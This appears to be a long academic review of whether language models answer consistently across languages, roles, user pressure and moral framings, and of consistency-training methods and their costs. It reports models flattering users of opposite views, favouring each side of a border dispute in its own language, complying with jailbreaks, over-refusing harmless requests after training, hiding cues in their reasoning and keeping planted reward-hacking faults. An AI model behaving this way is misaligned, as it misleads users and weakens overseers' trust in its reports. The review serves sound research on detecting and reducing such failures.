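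Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that intentions don't fix the meaning of words even when people speak. In one of their examples, a doctor points at a hospital room and tells a nurse when "she" should receive her medication. The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medication has still followed the instruction.

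Stone and Stojnić hold that the conventions of language and the structure of the conversation determine what context-sensitive words refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" is Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and Stanley if it describes a similar event. This explains how a structure can fix what a pronoun refers to, but not what determines which of the two structures a model has produced. It is also less clear how conventions would supply a comparison for "tall" in a one-line answer.

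One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's supporting arguments is weak, namely that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Only the input encoding is the same. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the model then computes a representation that varies with the surrounding text, and there is good evidence that these representations distinguish word senses. But a representation of the right sense isn't an intention, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

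Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people read ordinary meanings into chatbots' answers and learn from them, so a tester can compare what a competent reader would take two answers to mean. The tester can also add any detail missing from the question, such as "tall for a boy of five" or "legal in Austria". If the answers then agree, the original prompts probably left the model to guess what the user was asking.

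### A legal question in two countries

Suppose a model tells one user that voting at 16 is legal and tells another that it isn't. If the first prompt mentions Austria and the second mentions Germany, both answers are right because they concern different propositions. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) call such questions region-conditional in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a collection of over 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries. The answer is fixed within a region but may differ between regions, as with speed limits and prescription rules.

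Naming the country doesn't guarantee that the model knows its law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models scored 89 to 93 per cent on the European Union's data protection law and 29 to 46 per cent on Saudi Arabia's. Models may also apply one place's rule in another. *CrossLex* (2026) uses this error, among others, to write wrong answers for its questions about the law in China, California and Germany. So the tester has to check each answer against the law of the place in question.

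If neither prompt names a country, the model may guess from the language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, in English and Chinese, about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3 per cent of those in Chinese assumed China's. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed this tendency. Without that instruction, most answers described general principles or compared several countries.

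If two answers are based on different countries' rules and the model doesn't say so, they are defective even though they don't contradict each other. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may get China's rules and have no way of knowing it. Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers. A brief statement at the start of the answer is often better, since constant questions would be tiresome.

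### A capital city wrong in one language

Suppose a model says in English that the capital of Azerbaijan is Baku, and in Korean that it is Ganja, another Azerbaijani city. If it gives the same answer in most samples within each language, the difference is more than noise. It is a defect, because the question means the same in both languages, the Korean prompt adds no evidence, and nobody has asked the model to play a role. Nothing could justify giving Korean speakers the wrong city, whether or not the two answers come from one believer.

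The tester shouldn't assume that the English answer is the right one. Romanou and colleagues put each question to models in its original language and in an English translation. On widely documented facts about a place, GPT-5.5 was right 86 per cent of the time in the original language and 83 per cent in English. The figures for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were 38 and 58 per cent. GPT-5.5 wrote the translations, and mistakes in them may have lowered some of the English scores.

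Even a question about a country's capital can be ambiguous. Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz. A model that names one city in Spanish and the other in English may be interpreting "capital" differently in each language.

### Aristotle's astronomy

A model that says the Earth orbits the Sun, then denies it when a user asks it to speak as Aristotle, is playing a role. The fourth question is enough to establish that the two answers do not conflict.

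A convincing performance is not evidence of belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a judging model rated how well answers to open-ended questions fit the persona. Models that were only prompted scored 59 out of 100, and models fine-tuned on the persona's answers scored 87, but neither method did much to make a probe classify the persona's false beliefs as true.

Whether an answer given in a role is a defect depends on whether the user knows about the role. If a school tells a chatbot to play Aristotle in a system prompt that pupils can't see, a pupil may think the chatbot is stating facts. The model should also step out of character when a pupil sincerely asks whether the Sun really goes round the Earth.

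### A disputed border

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models which side was justified in international disputes. On seven issues, they asked in both sides' languages, and the models' answers changed sides with the language in 36.7 per cent of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Türkiye's in Turkish. An earlier paper, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), covers 251 disputed territories and describes a model that assigned one of them to Spain in Spanish and English but to Morocco in Arabic.

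Some of the reversals may be noise, because Alali and colleagues used only three paraphrases in each language and took the majority answer. When they asked about the Aegean in English, two of nine models changed sides between paraphrases. A tester can also include a question that should show no effect of language. In their study of disputed inventions, Guey and colleagues included a question about magnetic resonance imaging, which has several claimants but no dispute between countries.

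The next step is to separate the propositions. "Who governs the island?", "Which countries claim it?" and "Whose claim is justified?" are different questions, and the first two should have the same answers in every language. An ordinary answer key may not help with questions of ownership. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that the database Wikidata lists Loaita Cay under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. A model that answered "China" or "the Philippines" would be marked wrong for siding with a different claimant.

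If the model still favors the Greek claim in Greek and the Turkish claim in Turkish when both prompts clearly ask whose claim is justified, that is a defect. The language of a prompt suggests who is asking, but it isn't evidence about whose claim is better. A Greek and a Turkish user who compared answers would find that the model had told each of them their own side was right, and no reason for doing so would hold for both users. The model could instead give both the same account of the dispute, including each side's arguments.

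### An answer that flips after the user states a view

Alali and colleagues also tested whether an opposing argument would change models' answers. GPT-5's first answer was that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring. When a brief counterargument came before the question, its answer was that they weren't. Both answers contained much the same facts, including unemployment, corruption and the desire for democratic change, but their conclusions differed. Across nine models and 24 issues, opposing arguments changed the answer in 45 of 216 cases, from one case for Grok-3-mini to fourteen for Mistral 7B.

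The third question matters most here. A user's bare opinion may justify a small change in confidence, but it should rarely reverse a confident answer. Some of the arguments in this test added little more than an opinion. One was that Türkiye says Greece's control of the Aegean islands creates instability, which is not new information for a model trained on text about the dispute.

A model shows a defect when it agrees with two users who state opposite views and offer no new evidence. Changing its answer is not a defect if a user supplied a good argument the model hadn't considered, or if the model was close to undecided and said so. Stone and Stojnić attribute much of this excessive agreement to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports their mistake to one that corrects it.

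### A moral dilemma with one detail changed

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how 22 models responded to changes in 302 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

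- **Consequences:** 269 variations spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life.
- **Emotion:** 138 described the victims' suffering vividly, for example by mentioning "terrified screams".
- **Relationship:** 178 replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family".

Every model answered each version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options. The measure was the change in the probability of breaking the rule:

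shift = P(break the rule | changed version) − P(break the rule | original).

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The changes made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules more strictly at first shifted about as much as the others. These are averages, so a shift of ten points could mean a small change on every dilemma or a complete reversal on one in ten.

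Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Their answers shifted by 12 points when the relationship changed, 11 with the emotional details and 8 when the benefit was explicit. The models showed the opposite order on average, with explicit benefits having the largest effect. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as they did, although 20 dilemmas are too few to measure this precisely.

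The study had no control in which an irrelevant detail changed, so part of each shift could come from simply editing the text. But irrelevant edits shouldn't push nearly every model towards breaking the rule, so at least some of the effect is probably a response to the details that changed.

Whether that response is a defect depends on the detail. Replacing strangers with family changes the moral question, since many people believe that we owe more to our families, and different answers to the two versions can both be reasonable. Screams add little if the original already says that the victims are terrified, and a model that changes its judgement because of them is responding to the style of the description. Stating a benefit explicitly should matter only if the original left it unclear.

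Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions on how models should handle such dilemmas. The first is that models should decline to judge. This avoids imposing a moral view on users, but Sauter and Schirmer reject it because users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request, and because a model that helps people make decisions has to deal with moral details.

The second position is that models should follow fixed rules however someone describes the case. This suits institutions that must treat identical cases identically, but the model may also ignore differences that matter, such as whether an action is routine or urgently necessary.

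According to the third position, models should weigh circumstances as people do. But people disagree about which circumstances matter, so someone must choose whose judgement to copy, and a model that copies human judgement may also copy human biases. Sauter and Schirmer also argue that models' current sensitivity to context is shallow mimicry of patterns in text. Their experiment gives this claim only limited support because it measures choices, not the reasons behind them.

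A developer can adopt different positions for different kinds of detail. A model could ignore vivid language, as the second position recommends, and still give some weight to family ties, as the third does. It would still follow the rule of treating identical cases identically, because a dilemma about one's own family differs from one about strangers.

### Where the questions give no clear verdict

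Some disagreements between communities are about values. Romanou and colleagues include religious positions and interpretations of history among region-conditional questions, alongside speed limits. A country can set its own speed limit by law, but it can't make its account of a war true by printing it in schoolbooks. Moral questions are harder still. If "wrong" means "wrong by the standards of this community", then, as with "legal", a model can call the same act wrong in one place and acceptable in another without contradiction. If some acts are wrong everywhere, the answers conflict. The second question therefore depends on an unresolved dispute in moral philosophy. The sixth question doesn't resolve that dispute, because each user may reject the reason that satisfies the other.

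It is also hard to judge differences between answers tailored to users' expertise. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks about ibuprofen and the model says not to take it, but it tells a doctor that the combination is usually best avoided and may sometimes be acceptable with close monitoring. The simpler answer could be sensible advice for someone who can't arrange the monitoring, or it could hide an option the patient would want to discuss. Asking about the risk of bleeding in both contexts would show whether the model's factual claims differ, but not how much is acceptable to leave out for a layperson.

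The questions also make sense only if the model has a view to express. Eight of the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested gave an opposing answer to at least one of three English paraphrases of a question about whether India or Pakistan is justified in the dispute over Kashmir. If such a model favours India in Hindi and Pakistan in Urdu, the difference may exceed the noise even though the model has no settled belief in either language. It would do better to say that it is undecided. o3-mini was neutral when asked directly, but it took a side under each of the four other kinds of prompt, including one that gave arguments for both countries.

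## Training models to be consistent, and what it costs

Developers can use consistency training to try to correct a model that changes its answers for no good reason. This teaches the model to respond the same way when the context changes in ways the developer considers irrelevant. Researchers have mostly used it against cues, meaning text that suggests an answer without valid evidence for it.

Suppose a user asks a model what −8 times −4 is and gives the options (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. The model correctly picks C when asked only the question, but picks B when the user adds "I believe the answer is B". The developer wants it to pick C both times.

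### What each method matches

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) matches the words of the answer. The model first answers the plain question, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to the cued one. If the plain answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

L(BCT) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | cued prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to give the same answer when a prompt contains a biasing cue as it gave without the cue. If the model answered "C" without the cue and gives "C" a probability of 0.2 with it, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the target is the model's own earlier answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced BCT and found that training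 on one kind of bias also reduced eight others. BCT does need a version of the prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order, so no version of it is free from the effect of order.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) matches the model's internal activations. Let h(t, l) be the activations at token t after layer l. The loss is

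L(ACT) = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l; cued prompt) − h₀(t, l; plain prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model as it was before training. The average covers only the text after the cue, which both prompts share. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced ACT after a trial without any training. They copied activations from the plain prompt into the cued one, and Gemma 2 2B then resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time instead of 49.

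*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) trains each attention head to draw on each earlier token by the same amount in both prompts, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, where they also matched the activations inside the feed-forward layers, the network's other main component.

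*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) matches how often the model gives the cued answer. The model answers each prompt many times, and every answer to the cued prompt earns a reward of

r = −(p − q)(y − p).

Here p is the share of answers that name B with the cue, q is the share without it, and y is 1 if this answer names B and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, an answer that names B gets a reward of −0.15 and any other answer gets 0.35, so the model learns to say B less often. Once p equals q, all the rewards are zero.

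The reward in RMCT depends only on the chosen letter, so a model that reasons in writing can still mention the user's suggestion. BCT trains the model to reproduce reasoning it wrote without a suggestion, which discourages it from mentioning one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) found that RMCT reduced the influence of untrained biases at least as much as BCT did, and left models much more likely to mention the cue. Mentioning the cue helps people who read the model's reasoning see what influenced its answer.

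### Gains and losses in Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its written reasoning switched off, to resist wrong suggestions. Separately, they trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or wrap it in text meant to make the model comply. The table shows results in percentages, with the suggestion training in the first two rows and the jailbreak training in the last two.

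| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Right on exam questions with no suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Complied with jailbreaks | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answered harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so training left little room for improvement. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B resisted 74 per cent of them after BCT, up from 62 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. BCT also made Gemini much more resistant to jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled them. The test included only 105 such requests, which are far from typical of what users ask. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to the training data to reduce these refusals. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant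 text might learn to ignore too much.

In one experiment, Gautam and colleagues put harmless facts about a person's life before a question, which can lead a model to take on that person's identity. They trained Gemma 3 27B on facts about Hitler, using the answers it gave without those facts as targets. After BCT, the model stopped adopting identities in this way for all 44 characters they tested, including benign ones, so BCT had removed a general response to such facts and not only the dangerous cases.

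Training on one problem can also make another worse. After the same model was trained with BCT to stay calm when users kept rejecting its work, it complied with 87 per cent of jailbreaks, up from 49 per cent. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, whereas it should refuse jailbreaks.

### Consistent errors

BCT trains a model to give the same answer with a cue as it would without one, even if that answer is wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training on models that had been deliberately given faults. The training reduced some of the faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but made sycophancy worse. The paper recommends dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

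When only the wording of a question changes, no version is a neutral baseline to train towards. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, the method trains the model to give that answer to all of them, and it skips questions without a majority. It also pulls the model's probabilities under the less certain wordings towards those under the more confident ones. Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by about 12 percentage points on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by about 9. The vote helps because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than its rarer ones. But if the model repeats a misconception under most wordings, this training would remove its few correct answers.

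Languages have no obvious plain version either. Von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact from about 60,000 facts, each of which appears as the same multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They compared four ways of training two models with 7 billion parameters:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO brings the probabilities of corresponding answers closer together across languages.
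- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gives one point per correct answer, takes off half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a point if all 12 languages are right.

The table gives percentages for Qwen 2.5, the more multilingual of the two models. Accuracy covers the nine languages with the most training text. The last column covers questions without answer options, in ten languages that the training did not include.

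| Training | Accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | Right without options, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 5.3 | 35.8 |
| SFT | 61.1 | 8.7 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 59.4 | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 59.4 | 7.7 | 44.0 |

SFT gave the highest accuracy, DCO the highest consistency, and GRPO the best transfer to new languages and a new format. The ranking also depends on the model. CM-Align transferred best in OLMo 2, whose training text was mostly English. Even after DCO, Qwen answered correctly in all 12 languages for only about one fact in eight.

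The results for OLMo also show why developers shouldn't count agreement alone as progress. DCO raised the share of facts OLMo got right in every language from 1.7 to 6.4 per cent, but raised the share it got wrong in every language from 1.5 to 4.1 per cent.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Most tests of consistency training use only cues that name a wrong answer, although users are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for selectivity, the ability to follow a cue when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. A suggested answer came before every question and was wrong about 80 per cent of the time.

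All four methods made the models better at resisting wrong suggestions. Before training, on questions it got right by itself, Gemma switched to a wrong answer 49 per cent of the time when that answer was suggested. Training reduced this to between 9 and 26 per cent, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56 per cent to between 4 and 35 per cent.

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. They suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the suggested answer, before and after training.

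| Model and method | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row, because under all four methods' formulas the best possible result is for the model to ignore the cue completely, whether or not the cue is right. Its answers, activations and attention are then the same as without the cue, and so is the rate at which it gives the cued answer. For example, if Gemma answers D without a cue and a user correctly suggests C, BCT still trains it to answer D. Of the 239 training questions with a correct cue, the target answer contradicted the cue on 144 for Gemma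 and 114 for Llama.

Ignoring the cue also made sense given the training data. The cue was right about 20 per cent of the time, less often than a random pick from four options, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice question also already lists the correct answer, so the user's suggestion gives the model no new option to consider. It may therefore be too much to expect a small model to tell right suggestions from wrong ones in this test. The loss would matter more if the same training made a model ignore users who know something it doesn't.

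Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. In one version, they used an answer key to keep the model's correct answers, replace a wrong answer when the cue was right, and discard the remaining questions. In Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the influence of correct cues by 38 percentage points and of wrong cues by 30, averaged over several positions in the prompt. The new version reduced them by 24 and 23 points. It preserved more of the influence of correct cues mainly because the training had a weaker effect on both kinds of cue.

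### Cues in new places

During training, the cue always came first. Gupta and colleagues moved it to three other places and measured how much of the wrong cues' influence the training had removed. These are the percentages for Llama.

| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
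| AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

A negative number means that the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did. RMCT held up much better than the other methods in Llama. Its fairly good score in Gemma was inflated because the trained model had started answering D to about half of all plain questions, and a model that favours D appears to resist any cue that names another letter. On a stricter count that allows for this, RMCT removed only 18 per cent of the influence of cues placed just after the options and 10 per cent for cues at the end.

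To find out what the training had changed inside the models, Gupta and colleagues used a circuit they had identified in earlier work, a few attention heads that pick up the cued letter or pass its influence on to the answer. Resetting these heads to their activations from the plain prompt corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with 65 per cent in the original Llama and 82 per cent in the original Gemma. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. Most of the cues' remaining influence therefore still passed through this circuit.

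They also copied parts of the trained models' attention layers into the original models. For ACT and AttCT, copying from the layers before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying from those after it reproduced at most 8 per cent. These methods therefore seem to reduce what reaches the circuit, which might be why they work poorly on late cues. In training, ACT and AttCT adjust how the model processes the question, and a cue at the end comes too late to affect that processing.

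When Gupta and colleagues varied the position of the cue during BCT, the training also worked for cues at the end. It still reduced the influence of correct cues along with wrong ones, and in Llama the training became half as effective for cues that came first.

The evidence comes from two small models that answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. The comparison of correct and wrong cues on the same questions was exploratory, but the prediction that every method would reduce the influence of correct cues was made in advance and held in every run. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study by Tang and Khanna that trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's. Those models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer, so the problem is probably not confined to small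 models.

ACT on Llama would have looked like a near-complete success if it had been tested only with wrong suggestions at the start of the prompt. A better test suggests both correct and wrong answers to the same questions, and places each suggestion both before and after the options. It should also check whether training has made the model choose one answer letter more often.

### Training for selectivity

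Larger commercial models show a similar trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models exam questions with an assertion that contradicted their original answer, which was wrong in half the cases and right in the other half. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the asserted answer 78 per cent of the time when it came from the user, and 98 per cent when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus was much harder to mislead, but also much less likely to accept a correction from a good source.

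Part of this difference could come from how sure each model was of its original answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested each model with and without instructions that warned only against deferring to the user. With the instructions, the models deferred less to users but also followed trustworthy sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to corrections from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar overlap between the neurons and attention heads involved in giving way to pressure and those involved in responding to evidence. Trying to steer the two separately brought only modest improvements, which varied between models.

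Training models more directly to be selective about when they give way has had better results. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and branched each debate into several continuations. They scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should give way. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of example. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows the model's accuracy on separate trivia questions before and after the user expresses doubt and asks, "Are you sure?"

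| Training | Right after bad persuasion | Right after good persuasion | "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 73.1 → 40.1 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 → 55.7 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 43.9 → 43.5 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 73.2 → 73.4 |

The model trained only to resist barely changed its answers when challenged, but it rejected most good corrections. Its accuracy was also low before any challenge, because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. Training on examples of both resisting and accepting challenges improved both resistance and acceptance.

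Unlike BCT, this method needs an answer key to score the debates. Its use of comparisons between replies may also matter. Gupta and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung in which training on preferences between replies taught a model when to accept persuasion, but supervised training on the same targets did not. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded the correct answer whether or not the cue was right. The resulting models still performed well when the cue was right.

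A model can be selective about when it changes its answer without evaluating the user's reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer after the balanced training. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96 per cent of the time. How confident each side sounded added almost nothing to the prediction. The model had learned to switch when it already gave the alternative a higher probability, which works for trivia because the answer it rates as more probable is often right. It might do badly when a user has good evidence for something the model rates as improbable, such as an unexpected test result.

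## What consistency should be required, and of which answers

Contradictory beliefs make a person irrational, but the standards of rationality don't apply to objects such as toasters. Hofweber and colleagues conclude in *Are language models rational?* that whether these standards apply to a language model depends on how the developer trained it.

### When coherence norms apply

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is a mistake, while merely imagining it is not. A model fresh from pretraining has been trained only to predict text. It might do this best with a simplified, false picture of the world, and that picture wouldn't be defective. They conclude that such a model's internal states aren't beliefs, even if those states represent the world. Coherence norms don't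 apply to the states either, since the training text contradicts itself and a model that learns it well will reflect that.

Further training can change what the states are for. If raters reward true answers, truth becomes the standard for the states that produce those answers. A camera that keeps a model's states in line with its surroundings might do the same, as might pretraining on text that someone selected for being true. When truth is the standard for a model's beliefs, a contradiction between two of them is a fault, because they can't both be true.

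The weak point is the assumption that rewarding a model's answers trains it toward truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters also sometimes reward what pleases them. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI linked to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training selects for approval, a model can do well by agreeing with two users who hold opposite views.

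### A credence from token probabilities

Norms for credences also need credences to apply to, and a model's probabilities are for tokens, not propositions. Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other by asking, "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all replies that affirm p, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). The total for replies that deny p is ds(p). Then

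credence in p = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54, other affirmative replies 0.06, and negative replies 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question. The model's credence is the probability of an affirmative reply divided by the probability of any affirmative or negative reply, which is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The formula leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that a tester can later check whether the model's expressed confidence matches its credence.

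The formula doesn't make the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, but the philosopher James Joyce's accuracy argument supports the norm that they should. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower the total either way, to 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it doesn't. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens.

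The account treats assent as sincere, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie, as Hofweber and colleagues point out. It also uses a single form of question, and the same formula may give a different credence if a tester puts "You are Charles Darwin" before the question. Under the accuracy argument, each set of credences must be coherent, but the two sets must be coherent with each other only if they belong to one believer whose errors are counted together.

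### Sources that contradict each other

Suppose half of the training texts that give a composer's birth year say 1850 and half say 1852. After pretraining, the model should give each year a probability of one half, which is coherent and predicts the text well. Now suppose the texts that say 1850 are all in Russian and the others are all in Italian. The best prediction is then 1850 in Russian and 1852 in Italian, so pretraining directly rewards conflicting answers in different contexts.

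People also learn from sources that disagree, but a detective whose witnesses contradict each other shouldn't believe them all. Hofweber and colleagues explain that the world is consistent even when the evidence about it conflicts. A model trained for truth is in the same position as the detective. But it has also learned to reproduce its conflicting sources, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether this is a failure of rationality or a result of learning the text well.

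To separate the two, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but it is weak evidence, because a model that only predicted text would do the same.

Whatever pretraining rewarded, a hospital can still object if its chatbot gives nurses and patients conflicting facts.

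### Why anyone is held to consistency

If one person believes that a restaurant serving only local food can't be a chain, and another believes that any successful restaurant can become one, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. A single person who believed both would be inconsistent. In the draft book *A Life Hack with a Future*, Millgram (2026) holds that one of the main purposes of having selves is to mark which beliefs must be consistent with each other. Nobody could make all of everyone's information consistent, so we usually require consistency only within one self at a time.

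The demand for consistency is useful because it makes people investigate. Someone who discovers a contradiction has to find out which belief is wrong, or whether the concepts need revising. Millgram's example is Eataly, a company that managed to be both a chain and a place for local food. Eataly also shows that the demand can apply to more than minds, because a corporation is a legal person and has to meet similar demands.

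This suggests setting the scope of a consistency requirement for a language model by asking who can act on a contradiction. The model can compare its answers within a conversation and correct one. It usually can't do this across conversations, but the developer can investigate the contradiction and retrain the model. So it makes sense to require the trained model to be consistent across conversations on facts it learned in training, even if philosophers decide that each instance is a separate believer.

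### Four possible requirements

A developer could require any of the following:

- **Truth alone:** the model's answers must be true.
- **Invariance:** its answers must stay the same when the context changes in irrelevant ways.
- **Explained differences:** its answers may differ if the model can state the feature of context that justifies the difference.
- **Full coherence:** everything it asserts, in every context, must fit together.

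All four apply to assertions, so they allow a model to play Aristotle. The table shows how they treat other cases.

| Answers | Truth alone | Invariance | Explained differences | Full coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan's capital is Baku in English and Ganja in Korean | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| It is Ganja in both languages | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Greece's claim is justified in Greek, Türkiye's in Turkish | No verdict | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
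| Dinner is at 7 in German and at 10 in Spanish, with no country named | Allows | Depends on whether language counts as irrelevant | Allows if the model names the country it assumes | Allows |
| Lewis's three claims about Princeton, in three separate chats | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

If every answer is true, no two can conflict, so requiring truth would also ensure consistency. But an ordinary accuracy test can check for truth only where there is an answer key, so it helps little with forecasts, unusual diagnoses or disputed borders, where users may need help most. An average can also hide which users get more wrong answers. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time in both English and Korean has the same average accuracy across the two languages as one that is right 100 per cent of the time in English and 80 per cent in Korean.

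Testers can check for invariance without knowing the correct answers. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail being tested, then compare the differences between the answers with those that sampling and harmless rewording produce. But someone first has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and people often disagree about this. A patient's sex is irrelevant to the treatment of most cuts but relevant to the diagnosis of anaemia. If the list of irrelevant changes is too long, a model trained on it will ignore information it should use, just as the models trained to resist wrong suggestions came to ignore correct ones.

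When a model explains why its answers differ, the tester asks what each answer depends on, then changes that feature and others separately. If the model says it has assumed German law, naming Austria should change the answer, but translating the prompt while still naming Germany should not. The tester makes these changes because a model can invent a reason that played no part in its answer. Even a feature that did affect the answer may not justify it, as when a model supports Greece because the user writes in Greek.

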